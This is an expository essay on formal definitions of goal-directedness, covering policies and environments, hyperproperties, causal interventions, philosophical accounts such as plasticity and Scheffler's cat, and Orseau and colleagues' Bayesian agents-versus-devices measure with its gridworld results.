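# Goal-directedness as a property of a policy across sets of environments

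## Policies, environments and properties of sets of traces

Goal-directedness is the property of acting so as to bring about some outcome. People readily attribute it to animals and each other, hesitate to attribute it to thermostats, and rarely attribute it to stones. Under a test proposed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we may treat a thing as a rational agent, with beliefs and desires, when doing so helps predict what it does. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance.

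Several papers have formalised goal-directedness. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) computes the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, meaning something described directly by its input-output rule, without mentioning a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better than chance one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it optimises something. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change the rule it acts by. The motives are partly philosophical and partly about AI safety, since a capable system that pursues the wrong goal can do damage.

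All three definitions are based on behaviour, but they differ on which behaviour one must look at to say that a system pursues a goal. It could be a single record of what the system did on one occasion, everything the system might do in its actual surroundings, or what it would do across many different surroundings. Describing these differences requires precise terms.

### Policies and environments

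*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) models a system that exchanges signals with its surroundings in discrete steps, and makes very few assumptions. There is a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. A *history* is any finite sequence in which actions and observations alternate. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history where it is the system's turn. An *environment* $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after each history where it is the environment's turn. A *trace* is one complete record of the exchange.

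A policy and an environment together produce a probability distribution over traces. If the system moves first, and $h_{t-1}$ stands for the history before step $t$, then

$$P^{\pi}_{\mu}(a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\; \mu(o_t \mid h_{t-1} a_t).$$

The probability of a trace is the product of the policy's probability for every action in it and the environment's probability for every observation in it. Whether the policy or the environment moves first is a convention. This definition is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) labels the distribution over traces by the policy alone, which is harmless when there is only one environment, but here there will be several.

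Abel and colleagues also note a symmetry between policies and environments: swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every policy into an environment and every environment into a policy. So having a policy, as a thermostat does, doesn't show that a system has a goal. Orseau and colleagues' devices also map histories to output probabilities, which makes them mathematically the same kind of object as policies. Whether a policy is goal-directed must depend on which policy it is and how it relates to something that represents the goal.

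That something is usually a *utility function*, which gives a number to each outcome. Orseau and colleagues use one that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far at every step. The value of a policy is the expected weighted sum of these numbers, where each step's weight is the previous step's weight multiplied by a constant below 1. In a problem with one decision, expected utility is the average utility of the traces, weighted by their probabilities.

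In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row, and a piece of cheese lies in the left or right square. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the two positions are equally likely, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves left or right. Let the utility be +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The table gives the trace probabilities for two mice. The follower moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the right-turner goes right whatever it sees.

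| Cheese | Move | Outcome | Follower | Right-turner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | left | cheese | 0.4 | 0 |
| left | right | no cheese | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| right | left | no cheese | 0.1 | 0 |
| right | right | cheese | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The follower's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The right-turner's is 0.

### Trace properties and hyperproperties

Computer security already has a language for claims about what a system does. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as a non-empty set $T$ of infinite traces, treating a run that stops as one that repeats its last state forever. A *trace property* is a set $P$ of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in $P$, or $T \subseteq P$. "The mouse never enters the left square" is a trace property, so we can check each trace separately and reject the mouse if any trace has it in the left square.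 The right-turner has this property, but the follower does not.

A *hyperproperty* is a set $\mathbf{H}$ of sets of traces. The system has the hyperproperty if its whole set of traces $T$ is a member of $\mathbf{H}$, so the result can depend on how the traces relate to one another. The classic example is *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) states this as a condition on pairs of traces: whenever two traces agree on all inputs except the secret one, they must agree on the public output.

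No trace property can express noninterference. Consider programs with one secret bit and one public output bit, and write each trace as a pair (secret, output). The program that always outputs 0 has traces (0,0) and (1,0), and the program that always outputs 1 has traces (0,1) and (1,1). Both satisfy noninterference, so if noninterference were a trace property $P$, all four traces would be in $P$. The program that prints the secret has traces (0,0) and (1,1), so it would also satisfy $P$, even though it leaks the secret.

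If the cheese's position replaces the secret and the mouse's move replaces the output, noninterference means that the mouse's move does not depend on where the cheese is, which is true of the right-turner. The opposite claim, that the move does depend on where the cheese is, is also a hyperproperty but not a trace property, and it is much closer to what one would expect of a mouse that is after cheese.

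Every property of sets of traces is a hyperproperty by definition, so calling something a hyperproperty conveys little. Even a trace property $P$ has a hyperproperty that expresses the same requirement, namely the set of all subsets of $P$, which Clarkson and Schneider call the *lift* of $P$. It is more informative to establish whether a hyperproperty is the lift of a trace property and, if not, what kind it is. Requirements on averages are often not lifts. "The mean response time in each execution is under a second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all executions is under a second" is not, because a slow execution is acceptable if enough others are fast. Similarly, a requirement that expected utility be at least 0.5 allows some executions to have low utility if enough others have high utility.

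Plain sets of traces, however, leave out probabilities. The follower and a mouse that flips a fair coin can each produce all four traces in the table, so no hyperproperty over plain traces can tell them apart. Clarkson and Schneider solve this by letting each state in a trace carry the probability of the transition that follows it. They can then define a probabilistic version of noninterference, which requires any two starting states that look alike to the public to give every public sequence of events the same probability. Goal-directedness needs these richer traces too, since a tendency to go for the cheese depends on how often the mouse does so.

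### Safety, k-safety and subset closure

A trace property is a *safety* property if every violation shows up at some finite point and nothing later can repair it. "Never enters the left square" is a safety property because the mouse cannot undo having entered the square. A trace property is a *liveness* property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. If the mouse can wander forever, "eventually reaches the cheese" is a liveness property, because a mouse that hasn't reached the cheese after finitely many steps might still reach it later. Every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and Clarkson and Schneider prove the same for hyperproperties, using generalized definitions of safety and liveness.

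For hyperproperties, the evidence of a violation is a finite set of finite traces instead of a single one. An observer can collect such a set by running the system any finite number of times and watching each run for any finite length of time. A hyperproperty is *hypersafety* if every violation shows up in such a set and extending the traces or adding new ones cannot repair it. It is *$k$-safety* if a set of at most $k$ traces is always enough to show the violation. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the lifted safety properties.

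Noninterference, in its pairwise form, is 2-safety. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah, 2020) gives an example of a violation. Two traces have the same public input at every step, but in one the system produces a certain output at steps one, two and three, while in the other it produces that output at steps one and two but not at step three. Any system that can produce both traces violates noninterference, whatever else it does, but neither trace alone is enough to show this. Larger values of $k$ arise just as easily. For example, if a secret is split into $k$ shares and the system must never output all of them across its executions, it can take up to $k$ traces to show a violation. Requiring this for every $k$ at once is still hypersafety, but no fixed number of traces is always enough to show a violation.

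This matters for testing. Clarkson and Schneider show that checking a k-safety hyperproperty of a system reduces to checking an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies running side by side. *Hyperliveness* properties are at the other extreme. No finite set of finite traces can refute them, because the set can always be extended to one that satisfies the property. A limit on mean response time is one example, since enough quick runs would bring the average down however slow the runs so far. Another is generalised noninterference, a variant for systems that may behave randomly. It requires that for any two traces there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other, and if that third trace is missing, adding it fixes the violation.

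Removing traces from a set can also make it lose a property. A hyperproperty is *subset-closed* if, whenever a set of traces has it, every subset has it too. All lifted trace properties are subset-closed, and so are all hypersafety properties. Generalised noninterference is not, since one can delete the third trace it requires and keep the other two. Nor is "the mouse's move depends on where the cheese is". A mouse whose traces are (cheese left, move left) and (cheese right, move right) has this property, but either trace on its own lacks it. Subset closure determines whether a property is always preserved when someone replaces a description of a system with a stricter one that permits fewer traces.

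### Causal graphs and interventions

MacDermott et al. and Kenton et al. work with causal models. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. For the mouse that sees the cheese, the variables are the cheese's position $S$, the move $D$, and whether the mouse gets the cheese, $T$. Arrows run from $S$ to $D$, and from $S$ and $D$ to $T$. The joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on the variables with arrows into it: $P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(T \mid S, D)$. The factor $P(D \mid S)$ is the policy.

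An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside. It deletes that variable's own factor and leaves the others unchanged. This differs from learning the variable's value. If the follower from the table goes left on its own, the cheese is on the left, and the mouse gets it, with probability 0.8. If someone pushes the mouse left, that probability is 0.5, because the push carries no information about where the cheese is.

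One can also intervene on a variable's *mechanism*, the rule by which it depends on its direct causes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with another mouse, which cannot see the cheese and moves on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the utility is 1 for cheese and 0 for none. Going right therefore has expected utility 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left has 0.3. Shoving the mouse into the left square on one occasion is an intervention on the value of its position. This cannot change the mouse's *decision rule*, the mechanism of its move, because the mouse has already settled on that rule. Lowering the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 in every trial is an intervention on a mechanism. If the mouse can find out about the change,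 for example by learning over repeated trials, it can switch to going left, which now has expected utility 0.7. Kenton and colleagues give each mechanism its own node in the graph, a *mechanism variable*, so that an arrow can show the decision rule responding to the change.

The mouse that sees the cheese can respond to the cheese's position with one fixed policy, but the mouse on the ice needs a new policy to respond to a change in the odds.

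### What a policy settles in advance

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three objects: observations given actions, actions given observations, and the joint process that results when each side's output becomes the other's input. The joint process is a closed system, with no remaining inputs and only a distribution over traces. But a policy still takes observations as input, and it gives action probabilities after every history, including histories that the actual environment never produces.

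Suppose the cheese is always on the right. A mouse that always follows the cheese and a mouse that always turns right then produce the same single trace, in which the cheese is on the right, the mouse moves right, and it gets the cheese. The two are identical as closed systems but differ as policies, because they assign different moves to a history that never occurs here, the one with the cheese on the left. If the cheese were on the left, their traces would differ.

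Dividing the probability of a history $h$ followed by an action by the probability of $h$ gives the policy's probability of taking that action after $h$. This works only where $h$ has positive probability, so the closed system's distribution over traces doesn't determine the policy's action probabilities after any other history. Given the policy, however, the product formula yields a distribution over traces for any environment that uses the same signals. A policy thus amounts to a function from environments to trace distributions. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) relies on this when it describes a measure of intelligence that averages one policy's performance over all computable environments.

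An example in Baltieri and colleagues shows how much of an environment a closed system can leave out. The environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin flip, the other holds it fixed, and after each action the environment emits a noisy reading of it. If any sequence of actions is allowed, the bit can be held indefinitely and each further reading can shift the odds on it to a new value, so a full predictive model of the environment needs infinitely many states. If the actions instead come from a controller that holds at most twice in a row before it resets, only finitely many of those odds ever arise. A finite model then predicts the joint process of controller and environment perfectly, but it doesn't predict what would happen after a third consecutive hold.

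It does not follow that one always needs many environments. Suppose a single environment gives every observation some positive probability after every history. Then every history that the policy's own choices allow has positive probability, and the distribution over traces in that one environment determines the distribution in all the others. The equal-odds environment does this for the mouse's one decision, since the cheese turns up on both sides. What counts is which histories occur, and variety within one environment can stand in for a variety of environments. (One needs the whole distribution for this. A single trace shows one move in response to one position of the cheese.)

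So far we have assumed that the policy is fixed. Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy frozen after training is generally not an agent, while the training process that would have produced a different policy in a different environment is one. The mouse on the ice changes its behaviour as it learns, but we can still describe it with a fixed policy if we count all its earlier trials as part of the history. Learning is then one of the ways the policy responds to observations. This makes the histories much longer, and an experimenter who wants to see the response has to wait for the mouse to learn.

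## Why a goal is inferred from behaviour under varied conditions

A policy determines what a system would do even after histories that never occur. The idea that these unrealised responses bear on whether a system has a goal is older than any of the formal definitions and has roots in wartime engineering. Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says this work led to a short paper on purpose that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

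### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) ignore a thing's internal structure and study only its outputs and how they relate to its inputs. They call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the thing reaches a definite relation in time or space to "another object or event". A target-seeking torpedo has such a final condition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement is orderly without being aimed at any particular state. The mechanism they emphasise is negative feedback, in which a system uses signals from the goal to detect and reduce its error. Feedback need not continue throughout the movement, though. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any new information about the frog to reach its muscles, and they still class the strike as purposeful.

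Later philosophers looked for a test that would apply whatever the mechanism. Richard Braithwaite used the notion of *plasticity*, and Ernest Nagel paired it with *persistence*. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. The system is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon shows plasticity by flying towards prey from wherever in the field it starts, and persistence by changing its flight if the prey moves.

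The outcome can also be a state that the system maintains. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives the example of the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water and its muscles change how fast they release it, until the concentration is back to normal.

It takes at least two traces to show plasticity, because a single trace has one starting point and one route. If we keep only one trace of a plastic system, what remains is not plastic, so plasticity is a hyperproperty that is not the lift of a trace property. Persistence looks more like a condition on each trace, that the outcome follows whenever there has been a disturbance, though a trace without disturbances meets this condition trivially. Whether a gust of wind was a disturbance also depends on what would have happened if the falcon had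 not adjusted, which no trace of the actual falcon contains.

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* combines the two ideas in its definition of an *optimising system*, which tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller *target set*, and continues to do so despite perturbations. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program still reaches the right answer. A satellite is not an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Nor is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has got out.

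Flint treats everything involved as one closed system, so a perturbation is a jump from one configuration to another. If the jump ends inside the basin, the system in effect starts again from there. A system that reaches the target set from everywhere in its basin will therefore also reach it after any finite number of such jumps. Persistence thus follows from plasticity, provided the system's description includes everything that can disturb it.

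### The argument step by step

These accounts all support an argument of the following form.

1. A single record of a system reaching an outcome is compatible with the system having aimed at that outcome, at some other outcome, or at nothing.
2. These possibilities differ in what the system would have done under other conditions. If it aimed at the outcome, then within limits it would have changed its behaviour so as to reach the outcome anyway.
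3. So the difference between having the goal and lacking it shows in what the system would have done under other conditions.
4. We find out what a system would do under other conditions mainly by observing it, or systems like it, under those conditions.
5. So we infer a goal mainly from behaviour under varied conditions.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, illustrates the second premise with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left or right, the cheetah would have turned the same way. Fulda adds that a cheetah with a different goal would have acted differently in the same circumstances. According to *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, psychologists make a similar distinction, regarding habits as efficient but inflexible and goal-directed behaviour as less efficient but adaptable.

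The fourth premise says "mainly" because we can also find out how something would behave by studying its mechanism. An engineer who understands a torpedo's wiring, for example, can work out how it would respond to a moving ship without launching it. The second premise is the one critics have attacked, because some things without goals behave as it describes and some things with goals do not.

### The marble in the bowl

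A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side and rolls back if someone knocks it away. As Bedau points out, this makes it plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say the marble has a goal. The same is true of a pendulum and of many other systems that settle into equilibrium. Nagel conceded that if all of them counted, the concept would apply to nearly every process and would be superfluous.

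Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau tests several versions of this:

- If the system must have at least two independent variables, the marble fails, but a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
- If two independent forces must restore the system to its goal, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath passes.
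- If those forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood.
- Nagel's later version is that the organisation of the system must itself bring about the match between disturbance and correction. A Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine, meets this condition, since the match disappears when someone unhitches it from the engine. But a marble also stops returning to the bottom when someone shatters the bowl.

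Bedau concludes that the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without mentioning value.

Flint accepts the ball in a valley as an optimising system, but a weak one. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball alone, but a robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. A continuous range of systems lies between these two cases, withstanding more and more kinds of perturbation. The robot also has what Flint calls *retargetability*, which the ball lacks. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, while no comparably tiny change would make the ball roll somewhere else.

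This seems a better answer than another attempt at a sharp boundary, but it doesn't provide a scale. The robot makes the system robust to barriers but also fragile in new ways, since flipping a single bit in the robot's memory may disable it. Whether the robot makes the system more robust overall depends on which perturbations one includes and how heavily one weights them.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

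The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges, trying to catch a mouse that may not exist. Rosenblueth and colleagues can't easily explain this case, because they define a goal by a relation to another object or event and require signals from it, and a nonexistent mouse can't stand in relations or send signals. Their own example of failure raises a similar problem. A machine steers towards a moving light, overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings ever more widely until it misses. We know the light was its goal because they stipulate that someone designed the machine for that purpose, but a purely behavioural account can't rely on the designer's intentions.

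If a system can have a goal without ever reaching it, then, as Tugby explains, Scheffler's *difficulty of multiple goals* arises. A cat might crouch to catch a mouse or a bird, so if it need not catch anything, it is unclear why its goal is one rather than the other. Andrew Woodfield considered the reply that the goal is to catch a mouse because the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Scheffler's answer is that the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream.

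Varying the conditions further can help show whether the cat is crouching for the mouse or the cream. If the cat had watched the mouse leave through another hole, it would presumably have stopped crouching. If it had instead watched someone pour away the last of the cream, it would have stayed where it was. The goal of the crouching is inferred from which changes would have altered it, rather than from what else the cat would accept if offered. Some goals still coincide under all the conditions considered, such as catching a mouse and catching whatever small animal comes out of the hole, and separating them requires more conditions.

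There is a limit to what varying the conditions can show about a policy's goal. The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* reports an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that any behaviour maximises some utility function, for example one that gives 1 to exactly the histories that occur and 0 to all others. One can extend this argument to every environment at once. For any deterministic policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 at each step if the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy then receives 1 at every step in every environment, and no policy can do better, so it is optimal in all of them. For the mouse that always turns right, this utility function rewards turning right.

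Even complete knowledge of a policy doesn't single out a goal if every utility function is a candidate. One has to restrict the candidates first, for example to simple utility functions or to those defined over a particular outcome, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese.

### Counterfactuals or powers

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen under conditions that may not hold. Tugby shows that attempts to reduce goals to counterfactuals face the same counterexamples as attempts to reduce dispositions, such as fragility, to counterfactuals. One such reduction would say that the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that appeared, adapting its behaviour as necessary.

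Suppose a cat is crouching to catch a mouse, but if a mouse appeared, its owner would immediately offer it salmon and it would lose interest in the mouse. The counterfactual "if a mouse appeared, the cat would try to catch it" is then false, even though the cat is crouching to catch one. Philosophers call something that removes a disposition when it is tested a *fink*. Following a proposal by David Lewis, we could stipulate that the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties stay the same during the test. That rules out the salmon but not an *antidote*, which blocks the result from outside without changing the system. For example, prey might cast unusual shadows that disorientate a bird of prey. A *mimicker* produces the behaviour without the disposition. For example, a bird that aims to kill its prey but systematically wounds it behaves as if its goal were to wound. Adding "unless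 an obstacle intervenes" to the counterfactual doesn't help unless we can say what an obstacle is. We can't list every obstacle, and if we define an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome, the condition is trivially true.

A reductionist can respond by proposing a weaker condition. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases where the trigger occurs, a proposal Tugby describes as promising, though disputed. In the cat example, the owner with the salmon would then be one unusual case among many. But the proposal requires choosing which cases to count and how to weight them, just as a measure of robustness does.

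In *Teleology*, Tugby prefers to explore a different view, on which a goal is a *power*, a real property of the system that is directed at an outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs. The counterfactuals are then true because the system has the goal, rather than the other way round. A system can therefore have a goal it never achieves, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. Tugby contrasts this view with Nagel's, on which scientists may talk of goals but could in principle do without such talk. Tugby concedes that it isn't clear whether the powers view can accommodate goals that are impossible to achieve. Also, if powers need little plasticity and persistence to count as goal-directed, nearly all of them may qualify.

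Reductionists and those who think goals are powers can both accept behaviour under varied conditions as evidence of a goal, but they disagree about what a behavioural definition achieves. For a reductionist, such a definition could state what having a goal is. If goals are powers, it describes the usual signs of a goal, and it will give the wrong answer for a bird that has a goal but fails in ways that hide it under every condition.

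### Prediction as the test

The *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes three stances that Dennett distinguishes for predicting a system's behaviour. In the physical stance, we predict it from the system's components and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we predict it from what the system's parts are for, as when we treat a circuit as a set of logic gates. In the intentional stance, we assume that the system has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Moving to a more abstract stance is justified only if it makes our predictions more accurate or easier to obtain. If we know that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is trying to win, we can predict that it will probably beat a human opponent, even though we may not be able to predict its next move. Dennett goes further and holds that the systems we can predict well from the intentional stance are exactly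 the ones that have beliefs, whatever is going on inside them.

This criterion excludes the marble, because we can already predict its path from Newton's laws, and adding that it wants to reach the bottom doesn't improve the prediction. It also excludes utility functions made to fit whatever a system does, because writing one down takes as much information as describing the behaviour.

Whether assuming a goal gives better predictions depends on the alternative hypothesis. Shah objects that with any AI system we actually build, we could usually predict more by refining the model with what we know about the system than by assuming only that it pursues a goal. Someone who could calculate everything inside AlphaGo could predict its moves without mentioning winning. Bedau argues that goals don't depend on human interest, because undiscovered organisms have goals nobody cares about, and caring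 where a marble ends up doesn't give it a goal. A test of predictive success avoids that objection, since one hypothesis can predict better than another whether or not anyone cares, but its result still depends on which hypotheses are compared.

The predictive test and the counterfactual account can also disagree about the same system. If a mouse's cheese is always on the right, "it goes for the cheese" and "it turns right" predict every move equally well, so only simplicity could favour one description. The counterfactual account also considers where the mouse would go if the cheese were elsewhere. The marble is the opposite case, because it has the right counterfactuals but we gain nothing by predicting its motion from a goal. The two approaches agree more closely when the predictions have to cover new conditions, because a wrongly ascribed goal will then lead to wrong predictions.

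The formal definitions by Orseau and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues are based on prediction, while the one by Kenton and colleagues is based on counterfactuals.

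## Agents versus devices: a probability from one observed trace

Orseau and colleagues turn the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records one trace of a system and compares how well two kinds of description would have predicted its actions. A device description specifies the actions directly, while an agent description specifies a goal, from which the observer derives the actions that serve it. The better a description predicted the actions, the more probable it becomes.

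The probability doesn't depend on the system's internal workings. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go at a high level without searching ahead, so it is entirely reactive. A mechanical description of it would still be a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. For a falling stone, as for the marble in the bowl, the mechanical description is shorter.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

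The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, so each side of the comparison is a *mixture*, a weighted average over many hypotheses. Write $a_{1:T}$ for the $T$ actions in the trace and $o_{1:T}$ for the observations. The device mixture is

$$M_d(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}) = \sum_d w_d \, d(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}),$$

where $d(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T})$ is the probability that device $d$ gives to the recorded actions, and the weights $w_d$ sum to 1. The mixture takes the observations as given and has to predict only the actions.

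An agent hypothesis starts from a utility function $u$ and an environment $\mu$. Together they determine $\mathcal{A}^*_t$, the set of actions with the highest value after each history, assuming the best possible choices from then on. A perfectly rational agent would always choose from this set. To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues use an *ε-greedy* policy, which picks uniformly among the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and uniformly among all the others with probability $\varepsilon$.

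The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ either, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If $T^+$ of the $T$ actions were best actions, the average works out as

$$\pi_u(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}) = \prod_{a_t \in \mathcal{A}^*_t} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}^*_t|} \prod_{a_t \notin \mathcal{A}^*_t} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - |\mathcal{A}^*_t|} \cdot \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}},$$

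where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all actions. The two products come from splitting the probability evenly within each group. The last factor is the integral of $(1-\varepsilon)^{T^+}\varepsilon^{T-T^+}$. The agent mixture $M_g$ is then the weighted average of $\pi_u$ over the candidate goals.

Before seeing the trace, the observer gives each mixture a probability of one half. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{trace}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

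Suppose the mouse that sees the cheese before it moves goes to the cheese in all of 20 trials, ten with the cheese on each side. A device here is any rule that fixes one probability of going left for each position of the cheese, with all probabilities weighted equally. Ten identical moves in one situation then have probability $\int_0^1 p^{10}\,dp = 1/11$, and the moves in both situations together have probability 1/121. If getting the cheese is the only candidate goal, all 20 moves are best actions and the formula gives 1/21. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 121/142, or about 0.85. The agent hypothesis is more probable because one goal accounts for the moves in both situations, while a device has a separate probability for each.

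Oddly, the same formula also gives 0.85 to a mouse that goes to the wrong square in all 20 trials, because $\varepsilon$ can be close to 1 and there is only one wrong action. Restricting $\varepsilon$ to values below one half would fix this.

### Universal priors and the interpreter

The devices considered for the mouse were a small class chosen by hand. Orseau and colleagues also consider all computable devices, weighted by a version of the Solomonoff prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes the usual form of this prior, which assigns probabilities to strings by taking every program that outputs strings and giving shorter programs more weight. Here, a device whose program is $\ell_d$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell_d}$. If some device $d^*$ describes the system correctly, the weighted mixture of devices gives the trace at least $2^{-\ell_{d^*}}$ times the probability that $d^*$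 gives it. That factor doesn't shrink as the trace grows, so the mixture soon predicts almost as well as $d^*$.

The problem is that agents are computable too. One of the possible programs is an *interpreter*, which takes a goal as input, plans, and outputs the action probabilities of an agent with that goal. An interpreter combined with a goal is a device. So, as Orseau and colleagues note, describing an agent as a device, rather than by its goal alone, adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description.

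This limits how strongly a trace can favour an agent. Suppose the interpreter takes $c$ bits and each goal $u$ has weight $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is its length in bits. The device made from the interpreter and $u$ makes the same predictions as the goal and has length $\ell(u) + c$, so its weight is $2^{-c}$ times the goal's. Summing over all goals gives $M_d \geq 2^{-c} M_g$, so the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed $2^c$ to 1, however long the trace. This limit may be generous, since 100 bits would allow odds of about $10^{30}$ to 1, but it depends on the programming language rather than on the system.

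The *speed prior* also penalises a program for the time it takes to compute its output. A device that contains an interpreter is therefore penalised for all the time it spends planning, while an agent hypothesis gets the best actions without a time penalty. Unlike the Solomonoff prior, the speed prior is computable.

It creates the opposite problem, however. Only devices are penalized for computation, so if any device can be rewritten as an agent, for instance one whose utility function rewards doing whatever the device does, then everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by giving goals a lower weight, for example $2^{-2\ell(u)}$. They don't derive the factor of two, and it penalizes natural goals that take many bits to state as well as contrived ones.

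### The gridworld experiments

The experiments use much smaller classes of hypotheses. A triangle moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, so there is no correct answer to check the results against, and we can only judge whether they look sensible.

A device reacts to its last action and to whether the cell in front of it is a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts and more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The device mixture handles each context separately and puts equal weight on all action probabilities. The probability it gives to an action is therefore $(k+1)/(n+4)$, where $n$ is the number of previous visits to the context and $k$ is the number of times the system took that action there. The agent side has four equally weighted goals, one for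 each balloon.

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigns to the moves. Lower numbers mean better predictions. The odds in the last column follow from the difference between the two numbers.

| Moves | Device | Agent | Favoured description and approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 3 × 10⁸ to 1 |
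| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 10⁵ to 1 |
| Turning at walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 10¹¹ to 1 |
| Changing goal midway, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
| The same moves, without switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, 10¹² to 1 |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 12 to 1 |

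The device formula predicts a walk round a two-by-two block of empty cells well because the walk has only four contexts, and the same move always follows each. For 25 such steps, the formula gives a negative log probability of 18.1, close to the value for circling in the table. Guessing evenly among four actions would give $25 \ln 4 \approx 34.7$, so the four goals predict the circling slightly worse than guessing does.

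The detour to the blue balloon shows that the method tolerates a good deal of inefficiency. The route is nearly twice as long as it needs to be, but Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon compensates for the wasted steps. Guessing would give a loss of 91.5 here, so both mixtures capture some pattern, and the agent mixture captures more.

The wall-following result is less informative than its odds suggest. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to say the system wants to avoid walls, but respond that a simple turning rule describes it well. However, avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the experiment compared the rule only with wanting a balloon.

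In the switching case, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. No single goal explains both halves. Orseau and colleagues therefore add a *switching prior*, under which the agent keeps its current goal at step $t$ with probability $t/(t+1)$ and otherwise changes it. They also replace the average over all values of $\varepsilon$ with 50 fixed values, because the exact formula doesn't combine well with switching. The switching prior adds little loss for an agent that never switches, at most $\ln(t+1)$ by step $t$. For the system that does switch, it completely reverses the verdict. Both rows of the table use the same moves and differ only in whether the observer allowed for an agent changing goals.

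Neither description fits random moves well. Guessing evenly at each of 100 steps would give a log loss of 138.6, and both mixtures do slightly worse because they give some probability to patterns that aren't there. The method has no third category, so the 0.92 probability of a device comes from comparing two poor explanations.

### The environment behind the trace

The only evidence in these experiments is a single trace. The observer still needs the environment $\mu$ to work out which actions were best, because the formula for $\pi_u$ depends on what would have happened in $\mu$ after moves the system never made.

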